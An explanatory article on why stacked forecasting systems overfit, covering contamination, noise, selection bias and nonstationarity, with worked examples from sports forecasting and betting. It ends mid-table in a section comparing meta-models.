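# Overfitting in stacked prediction systems: why a model that corrects another forecaster can look accurate on past data and fail on new data

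## What a stacked prediction system is and how it can mislead

A stacked prediction system makes forecasts in two layers. First, a base model forecasts an outcome, such as the result of a football match, the next day's rainfall or the number of hospital admissions. A meta-model then takes those forecasts as input and corrects them, weights them against one another, or estimates which to trust. The name comes from *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992), which introduced the term for combining several models or for estimating and correcting the error of a single one. The method is now common, and *pystacked* (Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer, 2022) cites applications to mortality, bankruptcy filings and temperatures.

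If a base model repeatedly makes the same error, a second model can in principle learn to correct it. But a correction built on past data will usually look good on that data, whether the pattern it corrects is real or due to chance.

Suppose a football model gives the home team a 70% chance of winning. A second model, fitted to the first model's record, lowers this to 62%.

### The three jobs of a meta-model

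The simplest way to adjust a forecast is recalibration, in which the meta-model uses only the forecast probability. If home teams rated at 70% have won 62% of their matches, it changes every 70% to 62%. The idea dates back at least to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed and suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale. In residual correction, the meta-model uses other information, such as injuries or days of rest, to predict the residual, which is the outcome minus the base model's prediction. It then adds the predicted residual to the forecast. With a home win coded as 1 and a draw or defeat as 0, the residual for our match is 0.30 if the home team wins and −0.70 if it does not. The meta-model predicts a residual of −0.08, which lowers the forecast from 70% to 62%.

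Weighting requires at least two base models. Suppose another football model gives the same home team a 50% chance. A meta-model that puts a weight of 0.6 on the 70% and 0.4 on the 50% also arrives at 62%. The weights are normally based on the models' past accuracy. By default, the software that Ahrens and colleagues describe chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error among those that are non-negative and sum to one.

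A meta-model can also act as a filter, which judges forecasts without changing them. It leaves the 70% as it is and estimates the chance that the base model's pick, a home win, is right. If that estimate is 62%, and a bettor needs 65% to make money at the bookmaker's odds, the bettor skips the match. A filter can do harm by letting bad forecasts through or by rejecting good ones.

### Scoring the correction

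A forecaster needs a score to decide whether 62% was an improvement. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. For a single match, it is calculated as follows:

| Forecast for a home win | Home team wins | Home team does not win |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (base model) | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.0900 | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.4900 |
| 62% (after correction) | (0.62 − 1)² = 0.1444 | (0.62 − 0)² = 0.3844 |

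The correction raises the error by 0.0544 when the home team wins and lowers it by 0.1056 when it does not. Over many such matches, it lowers the average error only if home teams win fewer than 66% of them, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

If the true chance of a home win is p, a forecast f has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is the luck of the game, which no forecast can reduce. The second is the forecaster's own error. If the true chance is 62%, correcting a forecast from 54% to 62% removes that error and lowers the expected score from 0.2420 to 0.2356. Even this perfect correction is hard to see in a short record, because it improves the expected score by only 0.0064, while the corrected forecast's score for one match is about 0.14 if the home team wins and 0.38 if it doesn't.

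Older work may use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared differences for both possible outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 2 and, for a yes-or-no event, gives exactly twice the modern figure.

### Overfitting and leakage

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in the data used to build it. Its in-sample score, measured on that data, then makes it look more accurate than its out-of-sample score, measured on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, notes that a model with enough parameters can always fit the data perfectly, and that a good fit does not guarantee good forecasts.

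Suppose the football model is right, and home teams rated at 70% win 70% of their matches in the long run. They will still win 31 or fewer of 50 such matches about one time in seven. If they win exactly 31, or 62%, a meta-model fitted to those matches will replace 70% with 62%. This correction improves the Brier score by 0.0064 on those 50 matches but worsens the expected score on new matches by the same amount.

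Leakage is a different fault, in which a model uses information about the outcome that it would not have had when forecasting. For example, a model that uses the final league table to "forecast" matches played in October will look excellent on past seasons, but that table won't be available when it has to forecast next October's matches. Leakage is common in research. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites an audit by Kapoor and Narayanan that found it in 294 published papers across 17 fields.

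The damage from leakage depends on what leaks. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) added a meaningless category to each of eight datasets and replaced each category label with the average outcome of the cases in it. Including the test cases in these averages raised the test score by a mean of 2.42 percentage points of AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), with a wide interval of 0.62 to 4.89. Rescaling the inputs with the test cases included, which uses no outcomes, barely changed the score. In a further experiment with one type of model, the inflation was 5.87 points when a category held about two cases and 0.61 when it held fifty. In a category of two, a case's own outcome makes up about half of the average used to predict it.

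Stacking has a similar problem, because a base model's prediction for a match in its own training data already contains some information about the result.

### Testing on new data

The simplest safeguard is a holdout test. The forecaster sets aside part of the data before fitting or choosing any model, then scores the finished system on it once. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) defines the holdout estimate by this single split. The textbook section gives about 20% of the sample as a typical size for the test set. With a few hundred matches, that leaves few to test on, and the score can depend on which matches were set aside.

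K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing. The forecaster randomly divides the cases into k groups, or folds, often five or ten, then fits the model on all but one fold and scores it on the fold left out. The forecaster repeats this for each fold and averages the scores to estimate how well the model will predict new data. In a stacked system, this works only if the forecaster refits every step that learns from outcomes, including the base model, without the held-out fold.

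Cross-validation has limits even when done properly. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population, not the error of the particular model being tested. They also found that the usual error bars are too narrow. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 input variables, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Roth found a similar shortfall on real datasets, where nominal 95% intervals contained the score on a large held-out sample only about 55% of the time. A small error bar around a Brier gain of 0.0064 may therefore understate the uncertainty.

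Random folds also don't keep matches in time order, so a model may train on April's matches and then predict March's. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes the usual alternative, rolling-origin evaluation, which moves forward through the data and makes each forecast using only earlier data.

### Why a correction fails

The move from 70% to 62% could be wrong for three separate reasons. The meta-model may have learned from contaminated base predictions, it may have fit noise, or the base model's errors may have changed since the meta-model was trained.

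Contamination arises when the meta-model learns from the same matches the base model trained on. The base model's errors on those matches are unusually small because it has already used their results. For example, home teams may have won 80% of the training matches it rated at 70%, but will win only 62% of new matches with that rating. The meta-model then learns to raise the forecast when it should lower it. In *RAEGL* (2026), a study of corrections to a fixed forecaster of country-level data, the root mean squared residual was 0.030 to 0.035 in-sample and 0.063 to 0.067 on cases the base model had not trained on. A very simple base model hardly has this problem. For a Dow Jones forecast with one fitted parameter, the textbook section reports an error of 22.5 in-sample and 22.7 in time-ordered testing. When a stack combines several base models, contamination would give more weight to those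 that overfit, as Ahrens and colleagues note. The standard remedy is to train the meta-model on out-of-fold predictions, each made by a copy of the base model that did not train on the case being predicted.

Noise is harder to remove because it remains even when the base predictions are clean. Suppose the base model has a bias of b, and the meta-model estimates that bias from n matches. On average, the correction changes the Brier score by p(1 − p)/n − b², where p is the true probability, so it helps only when n is greater than p(1 − p)/b². With a 70% forecast, a bias of eight percentage points requires about 37 matches to break even. A bias of two points requires about 540, more than most leagues play in a season. *MORA* (2026) describes the same trade-off for time series, where errors in the estimated coefficients can cancel the gain even when a helpful correction exists. *Corrected Forecast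 Combinations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for forecasts that are already weighted averages.

Sometimes the errors have a pattern that the meta-model's inputs do not reveal. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) examined the errors of a fixed forecasting model on five standard datasets. Successive errors were related, yet a regression that tried to predict them from a single window of input data did worse than the plain average of past errors. A more flexible meta-model may not help, because it can also fit random fluctuations, a problem that *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls the "Corrector's Dilemma". That paper's method applies a correction only where held-out data support it. *One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (2026) takes a cruder precaution and multiplies every correction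 by a constant between 0 and 1. Halving the correction in our example would give 66% instead of 62%, which loses some of the benefit if 62% was right but limits the damage if it was not.

A forecaster can also select on noise by trying ten corrections and keeping the one with the best test score. Across 2,047 datasets, Roth found that choosing the best of ten model configurations raised the reported AUC by 4.0 percentage points. Part of that gain is probably real, because the baseline was a configuration picked at random and some configurations are better than others. Random seeds are a cleaner case because they change only the chance element in fitting a model. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 4.5 points, and in a separate experiment on larger datasets the inflation fell to 0.5 points at 10,000 rows. Nested validation, which repeats the selection inside each training set, guards against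 this inflation.

The last cause can occur without any statistical mistake. Suppose the football model overrated home teams during a season played without spectators, and the meta-model correctly learned to subtract eight points. When spectators return the next season, that correction is wrong. Forecasters call such change over time nonstationarity, and it can affect the process being forecast, the base model's errors, or both.

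A bad result alone is not enough to identify its cause. In *RAEGL*, a very simple correction, adding the average past residual to the forecast, lowered the gain on test data in 9 of 12 settings. Only 4 of the 12 used in-sample residuals, so contamination cannot fully explain this. Actual cases help to separate the causes. Stacked machine-learning models are the natural place to look for contamination, a single season of games for noise, and forecasts from the COVID-19 pandemic for errors that changed.

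Each cause needs its own test. To test for contamination, the forecaster refits the meta-model on out-of-fold predictions and checks whether the correction changes. To test for noise, the forecaster checks the correction on a holdout that nobody has used for fitting or choosing a model. Neither test will detect a change in the base model's errors if the test matches are drawn at random from the same seasons as the rest of the data. The 62% would look accurate on a holdout from the season without spectators, and only matches played after the crowds returned could show that it was wrong.

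## One season of games: how a useless correction can look profitable

A regular season of the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football, has 272 games. A forecaster can build a convincing record over that many games, but they are too few to distinguish a small amount of skill from luck.

Most bets on these games use a point spread, which is roughly the number of points by which the bookmaker expects the stronger team to win. If the spread is 6 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than 6, and a bet on the other team wins if that team loses by less than 6, draws or wins. Each bet therefore has close to an even chance of winning. The bookmaker profits from the odds, which require a bettor to stake 11 units to win 10 (Levine, *Beating Vegas*, 2019). A bettor who wins a share h of these bets breaks even when 10h = 11(1 −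 h), which gives h = 11/21, or about 52.4%.

### Twenty useless rules

Suppose a base model picks a side against the spread in every game and is right 50% of the time. Suppose also that nothing predicts which of its picks are wrong. Then no meta-model can improve on it, because reversing a pick with an even chance of winning gives another pick with an even chance.

The hit rate will still differ from 50% in most seasons. A single pick, coded 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard error of the hit rate over a 272-game season is therefore √(0.25/272) = 0.0303, or about 3.0 percentage points, which is about 8 wins either side of 136. A bettor needs at least 143 wins to profit, and useless picks reach that total in about one season in five.

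Now the forecaster tries to improve the picks with 20 rules. Each rule flags certain games, such as those played on artificial turf or after a home-team loss the week before, and reverses the base model's picks in those games. If each rule flags about half the games and the rules are unrelated, the 20 revised records behave like 20 separate sets of 272 coin tosses.

The forecaster keeps the rule with the best record. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 rules therefore scores 50% + 1.87 × 3.03% = 55.7% on average, well above the break-even rate. For 100 rules, the multiplier is 2.51, and the best rule scores 57.6% on average.

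| Rules tried | Standard errors above 50% | Average hit rate of the best rule | Average profit on 272 bets of $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | −$1,360 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 53.5% | about $650 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 55.7% | about $1,900 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 57.6% | about $3,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 59.8% | about $4,300 |

Next season, each of these rules again averages 50% and a loss of $1,360. The difference is due to selection bias, which inflates a score when that same score is used to pick the best of several candidates.

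An ordinary significance test doesn't account for the number of rules the forecaster tried. A single rule chosen in advance would win 151 or more games by luck about 4% of the time, so 151 wins would pass the usual 5% threshold. With 20 rules, the chance that at least one wins that many by luck is about 55%. To bring the risk for the whole search down to 5%, the forecaster would have to require 160 wins (58.8%) from the best rule, or test the chosen rule on games that weren't used to choose it.

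Rules that flag fewer games produce less inflation, because their revised records share most picks with the base model and with each other. If each of the 20 rules flags a random fifth of the games, the best revised record averages about 54.5%, which is still profitable.

Picking the rule with the best record over a season is also a poor way to find one that works. If one of the 20 rules had a true hit rate of 54% and the other 19 were useless, the good rule would have the best record in only about one season in three.

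### Fitting a correction to noise

A regression searches every possible combination of its inputs at once, so it does not need a list of rules to try. A simple formula gives the amount of overfitting this search causes.

Suppose the base model's residuals are pure noise with variance σ². A linear meta-model tries to predict them from p inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome (p here is a count, not a probability). Least squares chooses the p coefficients that give the smallest squared error on the n past games. One can picture the n residuals as a single point in a space of n dimensions, in which the inputs span a flat region of p dimensions. The fitted correction is the part of the noise that lies in that region. Each dimension holds σ² of squared noise on average, so the fit removes pσ² from a total of nσ². The average in-sample error per game is:

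(nσ² − pσ²)/n = σ²(1 − p/n)

On new games with the same input values, the noise is fresh and the fit removes none of it. The correction also still carries the old noise, which adds pσ² to the total:

(nσ² + pσ²)/n = σ²(1 + p/n)

The expected gap between a model's in-sample score and its score on new data is 2pσ²/n, which statisticians call optimism. If the new games also have new input values, the result is slightly worse. For normally distributed inputs, p/(n − p − 1) replaces p/n in the second formula.

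With ten inputs and one season of 272 games, p/n is 10/272, or 3.7%. If the base model gives every pick a 50% chance, σ² is 0.25. The useless correction lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2408 on the games used to fit it but raises it to 0.2592 on new games. The difference between those two scores, the optimism, is 0.0184. The apparent gain of 0.0092 is larger than the 0.0064 gain from a perfect correction of eight percentage points.

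If the forecaster backs whichever side the same regression's correction favours, the hit rate is between 57% and 58% on the games used to fit the regression, about as good as the best of 100 rules. On new games, the hit rate is 50%.

Fitting useful inputs adds as much noise as fitting useless ones. If ten useful inputs could together lower the Brier score by at most 0.0064, they would need about 390 games, or almost a season and a half, to break even. A single correction with the same potential improvement would need about 37 games.

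Some meta-models have even less to learn from. A base model that only picks the winner of each game might realistically be right 65% of the time, since *Wages of wins* (Zimmermann, 2017) reports that the favourite won 64% of the NFL games that had one in the 2015–16 season. Over 272 games, that base model would make only about 95 errors, and a meta-model that judges when it is wrong has to learn what those errors have in common. With ten inputs, the meta-model would have fewer than ten errors per input.

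Reversing a pick makes sense only where the base model is wrong more than half the time. In a group of 20 games, the model makes 7 errors on average, but by chance it makes 11 or more about 5% of the time. If the forecaster divides the season into 13 groups of about 20 games, the chance is about 50% that reversing every pick will look worthwhile in at least one group, even though the base model is equally reliable in all of them.

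### How many games real skill requires

The same arithmetic shows how long a real improvement takes to prove. Take a one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects real skill 80% of the time. The number of games it needs is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v/d²

Here v is the variance of a single result, and d is the gap between the true hit rate and the rate to beat. The two constants come from the normal distribution (1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%). Distinguishing a 54% hit rate from 50% takes 6.185 × 0.25/0.04², or about 970 games. Showing that a 55% hit rate beats the break-even rate of 52.4% takes about 2,250 bets, because the gap is only 2.6 percentage points.

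An NFL forecaster who bets on every game would need more than three and a half seasons for the first test and more than eight for the second. With a filter that accepts one game in four, the second test would take 33 seasons. After a single season, a meta-model with a true hit rate of 54% has only about a 37% chance of passing the first test.

Published comparisons often fall well short of these numbers. In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, Pitcan (2026) corrects his earlier study of Serie A, the top division of Italian football. That study compared several classifiers that predicted home wins, draws and away wins, with accuracies from 47.2% to 53.0%. The printed results covered 218 matches, so the standard error was about 3.4 points, and the best and worst classifiers were less than two standard errors apart. "No ranking among them is supported," Pitcan concludes.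 The new study added nine seasons and a better model, which scored 53.4%.

These calculations also assume that games are independent. But the base model can make the same error in many games, because a team it overrates plays 17 times and a rule change affects the whole league. Suppose the base model's hits and misses within a week have a correlation of 0.02. With about 15 games a week, the variance of the season's hit rate rises by a factor of 1 + 14 × 0.02 = 1.28, so the 272 games carry only as much information as 212 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.0 points to 3.4.

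The layout of a dataset can hide a stronger dependence between rows. *Not feeling the buzz* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2023) uses tennis data with one row per player per match, so its 15,854 rows cover only about half as many matches. The two rows for each match are linked because if one player wins, the other must lose. The paper accounts for this by grouping rows by match and by tournament when it calculates standard errors.

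Adding old seasons provides more games, but their results may follow different patterns from recent ones. In the Serie A data, home teams won 47.5% of matches between 2007 and 2013 and 40.2% between 2023 and 2026. A correction for home advantage fitted to the early years would be too strong for the recent ones.

Forecasters often deal with this by giving old matches less weight. The weighting that worked best in Pitcan's validation seasons halves a match's influence every 347 days. At 380 matches a season, even an unlimited archive with this weighting is equivalent to only about 1,040 equally weighted matches, or less than three seasons. Slower decay would use more of the archive, but it would also fit the model to conditions that no longer hold.

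### A contest with 433 entries

Forecasting contests select on noise much as the search through 20 rules does, with forecasters in place of rules. In 2014 Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, held a contest to predict the US men's college basketball tournament. It drew 433 entries from 248 teams. Each entry gave a win probability for every possible pairing of basketball teams, but only the 63 games that took place counted. The score was log loss, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the entry gave the actual winner. Lower is better, and an entry that put 50% on every game would have scored 0.693.

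The winning team combined two simple base models. One converted the Las Vegas point spread into a win probability, using 65,043 games from 12 seasons. For later rounds, where no spread existed yet, the team predicted the spread first. The other model used ratings of each side's attack and defence, in points per possession, adjusted for the quality of the opposition. It also allowed for neutral venues. The team tried more elaborate versions of this second model, but they did slightly worse on games from March onwards in past seasons. The chosen version had a log loss of 0.487, compared with 0.488 after adding every two-way interaction between the inputs and 0.493 for a larger version with three-way interactions.

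The meta-model was a weighted average of the two probabilities. In the tournaments from 2008 to 2013, the best weights were 0.69 on the ratings model and 0.31 on the spread model. But the ratings for those years dated from after each tournament, so they already reflected some of the results the model had to predict. The team recognised that this leakage might favour the ratings, so it hedged by submitting two blends. One put 75% on the ratings model and 25% on the spread model, and the other did the reverse.

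The blend that relied more on the ratings won with a score of 0.530. The other scored 0.541, which would have placed fourth. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.94, so their order after 63 games is very weak evidence of which weights were better.

To find out how much luck the win had needed, the team simulated the tournament 10,000 times under several assumptions about the true probabilities, and scored all 433 entries each time. Even when the simulations assumed that the winning entry's probabilities were exactly right, that entry finished first only about 12% of the time. It reached the top ten 44% of the time, and its median finish was 14th. An entry picked at random would win 0.23% of the time, so having exactly the right probabilities made a win about 50 times as likely.

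It is generous to assume that the winning blend's probabilities were exactly right. When the true probabilities were the median of the ten best entries, the blend came first in about 2% of simulations. When they were the median of all entries, it came first in 0.6%, less than three times as often as a random entry. The team concluded that good data and a sensible model had raised its chances between fivefold and fiftyfold, and that luck had also played a large part. Winning one such contest is therefore weak evidence that an entry's particular weights will win again.

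### What happened in later seasons

A filter tested on a few dozen bets can look profitable after very little searching. *The Impacts of Increasingly Complex Matchup Models* is an example.

*The Impacts of Increasingly Complex Matchup Models on Baseball Win Probability* (2025) compared a simulation model's win probabilities with the betting odds for 43 games. In 28 games, the two differed by more than the bookmaker's margin, and betting on all 28 would have lost money. Requiring a larger difference before betting, which the study calls a "cushion", turned the loss into a profit, and the study lists returns for several cushion sizes. But a hit rate over 28 bets has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and a larger cushion leaves even fewer bets, so luck alone would often make one of the cushions profitable.

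In *Learning predictive models for match outcomes in US sports*, Zimmermann tested three types of model with seven sets of team statistics, or 21 combinations, on each NFL season from 2009 to 2014. These are base models, but choosing among them carries the same risk as choosing among corrections. The table shows how each season's best combination did in the next season, compared with the average of all 21.

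| Season | Best combination | Average of all 21 | Same combination, next season | Average of all 21, next season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65.9% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| 2010 | 60.6% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| 2011 | 68.7% | 61.8% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
| 2012 | 63.9% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| 2013 | 63.1% | 57.1% | 62.7% | 58.7% |

The best combinations beat the average by 5.7 points in the seasons used to select them and by 3.3 points a year later. Part of their lead was probably real, since all five used naive Bayes, a simple type of model. The 3.3-point lead is slightly inflated because three combinations fell below 50% in 2014 and lowered that year's average. Without them, the lead is 2.8 points, about half the original.

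Zimmermann then bet real money, using a rule drawn from a single season to filter the naive Bayes model's bets by date. In the simulated bets for 2015–16, the model's NFL winnings had peaked in early November and then declined. Its bets on the National Basketball Association (NBA) had lost money until about the middle of the season and then partly recovered. The rule was therefore to stop betting on the NFL after the first week of November and start betting on the NBA at mid-season.

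In 2016, the NFL winnings peaked again, but on 9 October, at about €2,000. By the end of the month, when the betting stopped, about €850 remained. The NBA results did not recover, and nine days of betting wiped out all of the NFL profit. In the 2017–18 NFL season, every model Zimmermann tracked lost heavily in the early weeks. Two turning points in one season's winnings were too little evidence for a rule about when to bet.

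A correction can also pass a test on later data and still be wrong. Clegg and Cartlidge re-examined a meta-model by Ramirez, Reade and Singleton that predicted bookmakers' errors on women's tennis matches. One of its inputs was "buzz", the recent rise in views of a player's Wikipedia page compared with her opponent's. Ramirez, Reade and Singleton fitted the model to matches up to the end of 2018 and tested it on matches from January 2019 to February 2020. Two versions returned 17% and 29% on the money staked at one bookmaker's odds.

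Nearly all of that came from one bet. The data listed odds of 5.50 on Polona Hercog to win a match in Miami, but the best odds recorded across the market were 2.10. The strategy staked more when its apparent advantage was larger, so it bet 39% of its bankroll on what was almost certainly a data error, and Hercog won. Without that bet, the two versions lost 7% and 6%.

One strategy, which bet only on evenly matched players, still returned 12% over 262 bets. Clegg and Cartlidge found that random betting would do as well only 0.2% of the time. The original study had tried several strategies, but even multiplying that figure by ten to account for choosing among them gives only 2%, so selection bias alone doesn't obviously explain the result. But the strategy made no further profit between February 2020 and August 2023.

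The estimated effect of buzz on the bookmakers' errors also fell, from 0.009 to 0.001. Clegg and Cartlidge suggest that the market may have become more efficient, which would be a case of nonstationarity. But each estimate has a standard error of 0.004, so the fall is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, and the first estimate may instead have been too high.

A test is more reliable when the sample is larger and the correction is fixed beforehand. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, used NBA prices from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as a forecast, and here it was the base model. They first tried recalibration with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never slopes downwards. Trained on 1,627 games from earlier seasons and tested on 1,136 from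 the 2026 season, it worsened the Brier score slightly, from 0.2034 to 0.2044. The market's probabilities needed little correction, and the flexible curve mostly added noise.

Jia and colleagues also trained a residual model on recent price moves, trading volume and the activity of individual traders. They fitted it on games from early 2025, used games from late 2025 to choose among versions, and froze the chosen version before 2026. The trading strategy made a profit on the late 2025 games, although the confidence interval included zero, and lost money in 2026. The profit was measured on the same games used to choose the version, so selection bias would produce this kind of fall, though changes in the market could have contributed.

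Pitcan's study of Serie A used a meta-model with one coefficient, the weight given to a statistical model based on past goals when combining it with the bookmakers' final odds before each match. The study removed the bookmakers' profit margin from the odds, estimated the weight from 2,280 matches played between 2013 and 2019, and tested it on 2,660 matches from the next seven seasons. With only one coefficient fitted to so many matches, the meta-model could overfit only slightly.

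The best weight on the statistical model was zero. The odds also beat the model in each of the seven test seasons. A second model, based on shots on target, got a weight of 35% when combined with the goals model, so it added information. Combined with the odds, its weight was also zero. Both models had skill, but the odds already reflected the information they provided.

Pitcan also allowed negative weights, which make the market's forecasts more extreme. The earlier matches favoured a weight of −0.225, which improved the log loss on the test matches by 0.0006 (95% interval −0.0011 to 0.0023). Even with 2,660 matches, a gain that small can't be distinguished from zero.

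A one-line error, added deliberately to check the software, gave the statistical model access to results from just after the forecast date. This improved the model's score by 0.0123, more than its true deficit of 0.0067 to the market, so a model that deserved no weight appeared to beat the bookmakers.

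## Stacked machine-learning models: how the second model inherits the first one's errors

Contamination occurs when a meta-model learns from games the base model has already trained on. It can spoil the correction even if the forecaster has plenty of data and tries only one meta-model. The damage depends on how closely the base model fits those games.

### A base model that is never wrong

One-nearest-neighbour prediction is the extreme case. To forecast a match, this model finds the most similar match in its training data and predicts the same result. For a match already in the training data, the most similar match is itself, so unless two matches have identical inputs, the model makes no errors on its training data, however badly it does on new matches.

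Suppose home teams win 55% of matches, and the model's inputs have nothing to do with the results. On new matches, the model gives a home win a probability of 100% in a random 55% of cases and 0% in the rest, so it is right 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.495, twice the 0.2475 that a constant forecast of 55% would get.

None of this is visible in the training data, where every residual is zero. A meta-model that predicts residuals therefore has only zeros to learn from. A filter approves every forecast, and a meta-model that chooses weights gives the nearest-neighbour model all of the weight, even if a much better base model is available. If the forecaster instead fits a recalibration to matches that were not used to train the base model, it changes every forecast to 55%, because home teams win 55% of those matches whichever result the base model forecast. This halves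 the Brier score.

### Ratings for 32 teams

Most base models memorise only part of their training data. For example, a model might give each NFL team a rating and forecast the home team's winning margin as its rating minus the away team's, plus a home advantage. Only differences between ratings matter, so one team's rating can be fixed at zero, leaving 31 ratings and the home advantage, or 32 parameters. The forecaster fits these by least squares to a season of 272 games. Suppose the unpredictable part of each result has a standard deviation of 13 points.

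The formulas for fitting noise in the previous section give a standard deviation of 13 × √(1 − 32/272) = 12.2 points for the in-sample residuals. If the same pairings played again, the errors would have a standard deviation of 13 × √(1 + 32/272) = 13.7 points.

The gap arises because each game influences its own forecast. In any least-squares model, the fitted value for game i is:

ŷᵢ = hᵢyᵢ + (1 − hᵢ)ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎

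Here yᵢ is the actual result and ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the forecast the model would have made if it had trained on every game except this one. The leverage, hᵢ, lies between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average here is 32/272, or about 0.12. Training on a game therefore moves the forecast for that game about 12% of the way to the actual result, on average. At that leverage, if a model trained without the game would miss by 20 points, the model trained with it misses by only 17.6. In the nearest-neighbour model, the forecast moves all the way to the result.

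Ratings fitted to one season are usually too extreme, because the teams at the top were partly lucky and those at the bottom partly unlucky. Forecasters usually correct this by shrinking the forecasts towards the average. To find how much shrinkage is needed, they can regress the results on the forecasts. A slope of 1 means the forecasts need no shrinkage, and a slope of 0.5 means they should move halfway to the average.

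On the training games, this regression always gives a slope of exactly 1. If e stands for the residuals, then y = ŷ + e, and:

slope = Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ) = 1 + Cov(e, ŷ)/Var(ŷ) = 1

The residuals e and the fitted values ŷ have zero covariance because least squares sets the coefficients so that the residuals are uncorrelated with every input, and the fitted values are a weighted sum of those inputs. This holds however badly the model overfits, even if its inputs are random numbers.

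On new games, the slope is lower. Suppose the true expected margins vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 36. Errors in the 31 ratings add a variance of 13² × 31/272 = 19.3 to the forecasts, unrelated to the new results. The average slope is then about 36/(36 + 19.3) = 0.65, so a forecast 10 points above the average should be reduced to 6.5 points above it. Shrinking the forecasts this way would lower the mean squared error from 188.9 to 182.2, but a meta-model trained on the fitted values would not learn this correction.

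Choosing weights leads to the same mistake. Suppose a second base model uses only the home advantage and forecasts the same margin for every game. Averaging the two models is another way to shrink the ratings. The best weights on the training games are 1 for the ratings model and 0 for the simple one, but on new games they are about 0.65 and 0.35.

A meta-model that turns forecast margins into probabilities overstates the favorite's chance of winning, because it uses margins that are too large and a typical error that is too small. If the home advantage is worth 2 points and the ratings model forecasts a home win by 7, the in-sample record implies a 72% chance of a home win. With the correct slope, the expected margin is about 5.3 points, the typical error is 13.5 points, and the chance is 65%.

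### Out-of-fold predictions

To make out-of-fold predictions for the 272 games and train the meta-model on them, the forecaster would do the following:

1. Divide the games at random into eight folds of 34.
2. Fit a copy of the base model to the 238 games outside the first fold, and use it to forecast the 34 games inside.
3. Repeat this for the other seven folds, so that every game has a forecast from a copy that did not train on it.
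4. Fit the meta-model to these 272 forecasts and the actual results.
5. Refit the base model to all 272 games. For each new game, this model makes the forecast and the meta-model corrects it.

As in ordinary cross-validation, any other choice that depends on the results, such as which inputs to use, also has to be made again for each copy. Games in time order have to be divided differently, as the next section explains.

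In the example, the meta-model's slope would now be about 0.6 instead of 1. This is slightly too low for the final system, because each copy trains on 238 games, so its ratings are noisier than those of the model fitted to all 272. With eight folds, the slope is too low by only about 0.03, while the standard error of a slope estimated from one season is about 0.11.

Some systems skip the last refit. AutoGluon, open-source software from Amazon that trains and stacks models automatically, keeps all the copies and averages their forecasts for each new case (AutoGluon, *How It Works*).

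Wolpert concluded in 1992 that almost any real-world prediction problem should use some version of stacking. The textbook chapter *Chapter 15 Stacked Models* credits the modern version, which uses k folds, to Leo Breiman's *Stacked Regressions* (1996). A theoretical guarantee followed in 2007. As Ahrens and colleagues summarise it, a stack with enough data does at least as well as its best base model, provided there are not too many base models. The guarantee applies only as the sample grows without limit, so it does not cover a single season of data.

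### Which meta-models work

Wolpert left open what the meta-model should take as input and what kind of model it should be, and called these choices a "black art". Breiman worked on regression, where the outcome is a number. His base models were decision trees of different sizes or linear regressions with different numbers of variables, and his meta-model was a least-squares regression whose weights could not be negative. Ting and Witten (1999) report in *Issues in Stacked Generalization* that this restriction was crucial, and that without it the stack was not guaranteed to beat the single base model with the best cross-validation score.

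Negative weights tend to appear when base models are similar. Suppose two base models forecast NFL margins equally well, their forecasts differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best weights are 0.5 each. If the weights must sum to one, each weight fitted to a season of 272 games has a standard error of 13.5/(2 × √272), or about 0.41. In more than one season in five, the fitted weights are below 0 for one model and above 1 for the other. With weights of 1.3 and −0.3, forecasts of 7 and 3 points combine to 8.2, which is higher than either. Non-negative weights that sum to one always keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest base forecasts.

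Ting and Witten studied classification, where the outcome is a category. They used three base models: a decision tree, naive Bayes (which treats each input as independent evidence) and a nearest-neighbour model that weighted each of three neighbours by the inverse of its distance. A training case is at distance zero from itself, so the nearest-neighbour model's in-sample predictions would have been useless. Ting and Witten therefore trained every meta-model on out-of-fold predictions from ten folds.

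They compared four meta-models. Three were the same types as the base models, and the fourth was a linear regression for each category, with non-negative weights. Each meta-model received either the category that each base model chose or the probability that each base model gave to each category. The table compares the stacks with the single base model that had the best cross-validation score, on ten datasets. Where the two columns add up to less than ten, the remaining datasets were ties.

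| Meta-model | Given chosen categories | Given probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | better on 5, worse on 3 | better on 3, worse on 7 |
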